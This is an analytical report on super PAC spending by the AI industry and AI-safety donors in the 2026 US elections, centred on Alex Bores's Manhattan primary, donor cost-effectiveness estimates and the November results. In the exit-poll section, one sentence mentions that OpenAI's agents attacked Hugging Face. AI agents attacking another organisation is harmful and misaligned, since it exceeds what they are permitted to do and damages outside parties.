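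Early donations also act as a signal, because campaigns often announce how much they raised on their first day, and a large total helps to win endorsements. The most detailed account of this is Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), a post by an AI safety researcher on the forum LessWrong, published the day Bores entered the race. Neyman estimated that $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Counting only what the campaign could buy with the money, the estimate was about $190,000 per point, so more than half of the estimated benefit came from the signal.

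The law makes the second half of a full donation cheaper than the first. Of the $7,000 an individual may give, $3,500 counts towards the general election, and a candidate who loses the primary has to return it. Neyman put Bores's chance of winning the primary at 20 per cent, so the expected cost of that $3,500 was $700, but the campaign could still include the full amount in the total it announced. If half the value of a gift lies in the announcement, the donor gets $1,750 worth of help for an expected $700, or $2.50 of help per dollar.

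The advantage disappears once the last fundraising report before the vote is due. For that reason, Neyman edited his post in April 2026 to recommend $3,500 instead of $7,000.

These gifts are capped, unlike donations to super PACs. Bores needed at least 27 Anthropic employees to reach $186,000, and even a few hundred donors giving the maximum would have raised less than the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. A safety movement with many moderately rich supporters can do well under the caps, but it needs a super PAC to match a single investor who can give $25 million.

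### Was Bores a good use of the money?

Neyman called Bores one of the best opportunities he had found for reducing the risk of human extinction. He guessed that electing him would lower that risk by about one in 5,000, because a congressman who put AI safety first could steer federal spending, improve bills and perhaps rise to higher office. With his cost estimate, that works out to about $4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. One reader said he had seen $100 million treated as a good price for the same reduction.

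The calculation's estimate of what a vote costs is more reliable than its estimate of how much one of 435 House members changes the chance of extinction. Neyman could base the first on past campaigns, though even there he thought the true figure for one point might well lie anywhere from $40,000 to $170,000. Nobody has data on the second, and if the real effect were a hundred times smaller than estimated, the gift would look poor by the same reader's standard.

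Another commenter doubted Bores himself because he had praised SB 53 as a way to "win the AI race", and worried that electing someone who wanted moderate rules might make strong rules less likely. Others saw the election mainly as a test of whether politicians would stand up to the industry. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider supporting Alex Bores* argued that the industry was trying to show every politician that supporting AI regulation was "political suicide".

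### The warning about government jobs

Neyman told readers to consider their careers before donating. Federal donations are public, and he believed the Trump administration was illegally using loyalty tests in hiring for some jobs. His best guess was that it also held donations to Democrats against applicants for at least some roles. He advised people who hoped to work in the federal government and had no recent record of such donations to take that into account.

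One commenter replied that effective altruists were "far too paranoid" about this, noting that JD Vance had once called Trump "cultural heroin" and still became his vice-president. Another called that advice irresponsible and said people working in government had told him the administration was checking applicants' support for Democrats. Vance is a poor comparison, because a famous convert can offer something a junior applicant can't. But the claim about checks is second-hand, and nobody in the thread documented a case of someone losing a job over a donation.

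Neyman's estimates imply that even a small risk to a career in AI governance could outweigh the good done by a donation. He guessed that it costs $500,000 to $1 million to create one additional such career, and that money given to Bores did more good than money spent that way, though less than ten times as much. On those figures, a $3,500 gift did as much good as spending between $3,500 and $35,000 on creating careers. For someone otherwise certain to have such a career, giving would be a mistake if it cut their chance of having one by more than about 7 per cent, and perhaps by as little as 0.4 per cent. The people best placed to influence policy from inside government therefore had the strongest reason not to give, while an engineer with no such plans risked little.

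### An answer to an attack, or a tie to one company and one party?

Donors mostly explained their gifts as self-defence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money shaped what candidates were willing to say. The timing of other gifts supports his account, since Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, when Bores lost. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending.

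But giving in self-defence also made it easy to describe the contest as a feud between two companies. Leading the Future attacked Bores for the help he received from rival PACs, and safety-minded committees spent well over twice as much for him as the network spent against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores had wanted to run against the AI industry's money but became its largest beneficiary. The winner, Micah Lasher, promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies".

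The objection is strongest against Anthropic's part in the campaign. The company's restriction kept its own money out of the advertisements, but its chief executive and staff gave much of the money whose source is public, and the company at first did little to correct the belief that it was paying for all the advertisements. Advocates who want strict rules for every laboratory, including Anthropic, then had to explain why their champions depended on people who work there. Legally, the donors act as private citizens, but few voters will distinguish between the donors and the company, and safety groups did not make that distinction for Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

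The charge of partisanship is weaker, at least for Public First. In *Anthropic Cash Fueling “Get-Trump” Candidates And Bankrolling Democrat Polling Machine*, the pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer said Jobs and Democracy channeled Anthropic's money to Democrats who wanted Trump removed. She was right that the group had spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who has called for his impeachment. But outside the Bores race, Public First spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans in the primaries and $2.8 million supporting Democrats. Later spending for Wiener made the two sums roughly equal.

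The Guardrails Alliance is closer to one party, the Democrats. Thomas told The New York Times, in a remark reprinted by Blavity, that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". She also urged Democrats to claim the issue. Some Democrats objected to the group, warning that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI. Leading the Future argued that advocates should build a broad coalition because any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. This advice served the network's interests, but the 60-vote figure is correct.

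Days before the election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and a voter-turnout group in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic's $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which relays a New York Post report on a state filing. The largest share, $525,000, went to the state party. The donations weakened Anthropic's claim to work across party lines. Anthropic's promise about its gifts to Public First did not cover this money, and a party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot".

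## Did the money decide elections or change lawmakers' positions?

AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan reported. The money probably changed few results, because most of it went to candidates who were likely to win anyway or to one primary in which the two sides advertised against each other. There is little evidence that the spending frightened lawmakers away from AI rules, although such fear is hard to detect.

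### The Bores primary

Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers the middle of Manhattan. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the winner of the primary was almost certain to take the seat. The following month, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target because he had written the RAISE Act. One of its early advertisements attacked the act, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to NPR.

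Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. Calvin wants laws like the RAISE Act, but his account fits the lift that Weigel noticed at the time.

Totals for spending on Bores differ because sources count different things. Public First's super PACs spent about $13.2 million supporting him according to federal filings, or $15 million by the group's own account. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, added $3.3 million, and the Guardrails Alliance gave $250,000. These add up to about $18.6 million using Public First's own figure, which is probably the basis for the "nearly $19 million" in Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him.

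That comparison makes Bores look far better funded than his opponents, but it leaves out spending on other candidates. A super PAC supported by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member. Bloomberg, Nadler and Governor Hochul also endorsed Lasher. Outside spending for Lasher and against Bores totaled about $18 million, roughly what outside groups spent supporting Bores.

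Lasher won on 23 June. With 85 per cent of votes counted, he had 39.1 per cent, Bores had 35 and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 11, according to HR NEWS (2026).

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the attack worked. Eric Neyman, the AI safety researcher who urged people to donate to Bores, put his chance of winning at 20 per cent on the day he entered, before Leading the Future had named him. On that estimate, Bores had an 80 per cent chance of losing if the attack had no effect, and a 90 per cent chance if it halved his chance of winning. These figures are so close that his loss barely helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

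Bores's rise from single digits to 35 per cent doesn't prove a backlash either. More than $13 million of supportive advertising could have produced much of it, and candidates in a crowded field often gain as voters learn their names. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's method does not work for AI, and noted that Bores had gained support while under attack. Bores probably gained from the attention, but nobody ran a comparison that could show how much.

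The industry's $8 million seems to have achieved little in policy. Leading the Future opposed Bores, the legislator who knew the subject best, but he lost to Lasher, another supporter of the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

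The network did not celebrate the defeat. Josh Vlasto told Axios that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the muted response as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. The network may also have decided that boasting would bring more bad publicity.

### The results in November

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's in the general election. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, with two races still uncalled. One was in Mississippi, where Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The group therefore had 41 or 42 winners, or 85 or 88 per cent. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59 per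 cent.

These rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If a committee with no influence backed 40 candidates who each had a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance, it could expect about 43 winners out of 48, slightly more than Leading the Future had.

Backing favourites can greatly inflate a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC network that Leading the Future copied, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates.

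Nobody has published the same breakdown for Leading the Future, but its spending followed a similar pattern. Sledge found that by 26 October the two AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, because most of it went to primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by then, of which about $2.3 million (31 per cent) went to competitive races.

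The 5 per cent figure leaves out the last week of the campaign. Wired later put Leading the Future's spending on the general election at about $10 million. Even if all of the extra $2.6 million had gone to close races, the share would have been about 9 per cent.

Public First's lower win rate partly reflects its choice of harder races. Several of its candidates were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and one of its losing candidates was Bores. It also backed far fewer candidates than planned. Brad Carson had expected to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to the article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

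### What happened in the close races

The competitive contests, though few, give a better idea of what the money could do. Most of the sums below come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | Graham lost |
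| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
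| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future; the Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Florida, 25th district | over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primaries, from Leading the Future | Moskowitz won |

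Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, also supported losing Republican senators or candidates in Iowa and Kansas. Its Kansas advertisement praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

Party predicts these results better than the source of the money does. Every Republican in the table lost, including the one Public First had helped in his primary, and the Democrat won with industry money behind him. Republicans did win some contested races elsewhere. In Nebraska, Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat. Public First had spent $263,000 supporting him in his primary, but the crypto industry spent far more, $13.5 million, against his opponent in the general election.

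The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Graham, the sitting senator, received 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, joined the spending in the final weeks (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Published spending totals for the race vary with the committees and dates each source includes.

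The swing against Republicans could have beaten Graham without any argument about AI, although Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Mississippi, which Trump had won by 20 points, to a Democrat who campaigned mainly on health care and the cost of living. CBS News blamed an unpopular war in Iran and high prices for the Republicans' trouble across the country.

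Far larger spending also failed to stop that swing. Miller and colleagues reported that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### When campaign advertising persuades

Donors prefer likely winners, so it is hard to tell from win rates or spending data whether money affected the result. In a 1994 paper, the economist Steven Levitt tried to address this by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that differences in their quality largely cancelled out. He found that extra spending had a very small effect on the vote.

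Field experiments isolate the effect of campaigning better because researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign reaches. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on how people vote in general elections was zero. Most voters already prefer one party and get most of the information they want from the party label on the ballot.

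They found exceptions in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels don't distinguish the choices and campaign contact could persuade people. In general elections, contact sometimes worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign put great effort into finding persuadable voters. Contact long before a general election could also have an effect, but it faded.

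In an earlier experiment, Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomise where and when it broadcast about $2 million of early television advertising. Perry's support rose by several percentage points where the advertising was heaviest, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found small effects where Kalla and Broockman found none. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that television advertising shifts votes, with larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. They did not assign advertisements at random, but they studied real campaigns at full scale. Both findings imply that effects should be largest where voters know least about the candidates.

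This research supports Leading the Future's explanation of its strategy. According to UA.News, the network told TechCrunch that it had concentrated on primaries because money there does more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy. A primary in a safe seat also decides who goes to Congress. Fox News reported that the network had pledged $1.5 million to candidates facing primary opponents in three reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa.

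By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates the network supported had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. That record is impressive, but it has the same weakness as the November one. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates in the Fox News report, and his endorsement helps a great deal in a Republican primary.

Critics give a less flattering reason for the network's small part in the general election. Sledge quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, as saying that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centre construction. Both reasons could be true. The network still had $34 million in cash in late October, so it could have afforded to spend on many more close races, and Fairshake spent heavily on such races.

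Advertising should matter most in elections like the Bores contest, which had several Democrats on the ballot and no party label to separate them. Attacks from outside groups often have an advantage in such elections too. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov found in a 2012 experiment that viewers blamed a candidate for running a negative advertisement but had nobody to blame when an unknown group ran it. In 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that telling viewers about the group's donors made such an attack less effective. Bores focused on the investors behind the attack, which may have removed the advantage that an unfamiliar sponsor normally has.

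### What the exit polls measured

In November, two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In March, 57 per cent had said in an NBC News survey that its risks outweighed its benefits. The questions were different, so the gap is only a rough guide to how opinion changed over the year.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. That is hard to reconcile with a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cited in June. The survey found that AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

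The two polls asked different questions. People asked about one subject at a time can call ten of them major factors, but a ranking makes them choose. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which affect electricity bills and local land. Opinion may also have shifted because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after the Blue Rose survey. The 56 per cent figure does not show that AI decided how those people voted, and it does not by itself show which candidates they chose because of AI.

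Local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence, because people had to act on their opinion. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. A politician could reasonably conclude that siding with the industry on data centres loses votes, but the results are much weaker evidence of how voters feel about safety tests for advanced models.

### Did the money deter lawmakers?

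A network can lose elections and still change policy if lawmakers avoid AI bills for fear of becoming its next target. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that much of the spending was a signal to other politicians. The industry wanted to show them that leading a push for regulation without its input would make them targets, and Public First wanted to show them that it would protect them.

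Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argued in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that an interest group can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents. If the threat works, the group never has to spend the money, so public spending records understate its influence. This also makes the theory hard to test, because a successful threat and an empty one can both leave no spending on record.

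A legislator considering sponsoring a strict AI bill has to judge how likely an attack is and how much it would hurt. Suppose the network attacks one sponsor in ten, and an attack lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the chance of winning by half a point on average, which many legislators would accept for a popular cause. If an attack brings in donations and publicity, as it did for Bores, it might not lower the chance of winning at all.

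Leading the Future's choice of targets kept the first of those numbers low. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also ran for the House in 2026. The network's federal committees did not oppose either of them in the primaries, and both won in November with help from Public First. Lasher had put his name to the same bill as Bores but faced no industry campaign. Other legislators may conclude that the industry only sometimes punishes the most prominent author of a bill and leaves the others alone.

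Doug Fiefia's primary win in Utah is another reason to doubt the threat. The White House had opposed his AI bill, and Axios reported that he made an issue of the money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" in the Republican primary, which he won. He now plans to reintroduce the bill. White House pressure did help stop it in 2026, but the president's staff have more influence over Republican legislators than a super PAC does.

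The most plausible case of deterrence is Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act in December 2025. Leading the Future had targeted the bill's author a month earlier, showing that it would spend in her state, and she was up for election the following year. But no public evidence links her changes to the super PAC. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024, when no AI super PAC existed, so ordinary lobbying and a governor's worry about driving away employers could explain both decisions.

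Research on campaign money in general partly supports the industry's critics. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, they found no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. Contributions seem to have more effect on access. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request described the participants as donors.

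Access is valuable to an industry that mostly wants to prevent or soften laws. A bill needs the support of the House, 60 senators and usually the president, so opponents need to stop it at only one of those points. Republicans will hold 44 Senate seats in the new Congress, and 41 senators can block a bill. An industry that kept 41 of those Republicans on its side could stop a law without having helped elect any of them.

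### What the winners did with the industry's support

Byron Donalds is the clearest example of a candidate who received help and then disagreed with his backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for his campaign for governor of Florida. The governor-elect later endorsed state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's funders oppose, according to NDTV Profit. His Republican predecessor, Ron DeSantis, had taken a similar position, and by then Donalds had to worry more about Florida's voters than about an ally's advertisements.

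Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of the Leading the Future network, is a weaker example. After his election he called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". The network would not use language that strong, but it also says it wants federal rules. McAdams would break with it only if he supported strict rules that its donors oppose, or let states keep stricter ones.

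Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, said after the election that he had concerns about AI and that federal law must preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's own position. On the other side, Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had supported in North Carolina, promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency. Neither statement proves that money changed a candidate's mind, since both networks looked for candidates who already leaned their way. Donalds's case is more informative because his position moved away from the one the money supported.

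### Two donors withdraw

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, decided not to give Leading the Future another $25 million, the largest gift it was expecting. OpenAI employees had objected strongly to his part in the network after the Bores race, and the New York Times reported in September that he had backed out. Their objections probably mattered more to him than the election results, since he withdrew before November and the network had technically won its fight in Manhattan.

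Ron Conway, the only prominent Democrat among the network's named funders, distanced himself from it in mid-October. His spokesman said he would not give again, and Conway started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. The network could easily replace his known gift of $500,000, but it is harder to replace a Democrat whose name helped it claim support from both parties.

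Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman's colleague, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He had reason to distance OpenAI from the network, which many people in Washington treated as the company's own. The withdrawals did not leave Leading the Future short of money in 2026, and it finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. They matter more for the next election, because most of its money had come from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, and one of those sources has stopped giving.

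### How the networks read the result

Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". His network's results do not quite support that, since seven of its 17 candidates lost and the industry's candidates won far more seats. The exit polls offer better support for his claim. He told Miller and colleagues that AI safety would become a test for candidates of both parties in 2028.

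Leading the Future pointed to its winning candidates and to the 60 votes any law will need in the Senate. It says it will spend again in 2028. In July it had told Axios that its money was building a "deep bench" of supporters in Congress. One election cannot show whether it has succeeded, because the new members have not yet voted on an AI bill.

The Guardrails Alliance could point to the defeats of Flint and of Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles congressman. Gomez's loss to Angela Gonzalez-Torres is more interesting because he is a Democrat, so a national swing against Republicans cannot explain it. Guardrails spent $300,000 supporting her and also advertised against him. Nobody has published evidence that voters in the district cared about the source of his support. In 2028, Guardrails plans to keep opposing candidates who accept the industry's help.

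Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, thinks lawmakers will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. That would be the opposite of what Leading the Future set out to achieve. Members of Congress have begun to act as though regulation is popular.

### Congress since the election

House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia lead it with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and it already has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Joining doesn't commit a member to any vote, but a Republican who feared the industry's money would have had an easy reason not to join.

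The largest change on paper is Lori Trahan's rewriting of the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive it, which she announced 16 days after the election. The new Democratic majorities are enough to explain the change, since she no longer needs as many Republican votes in the House and had never depended on either network.

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on building permits and energy that would also require regulators to protect electricity customers from costs created by data centres. The margin shows how widely senators now worry about electricity bills. Members of both parties also want to restrict chip exports in the annual defence bill, but much of the momentum for that came from a scandal over links between the head of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese agent.

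Incoming members are adding pressure against the industry. William Lawrence, elected in Michigan after a campaign against local data centres, has called for a pause in AI development. Democrats have not agreed on who should handle AI in Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen on 1 December to remain Democratic leader. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, and Schumer has not said whether he wants one.
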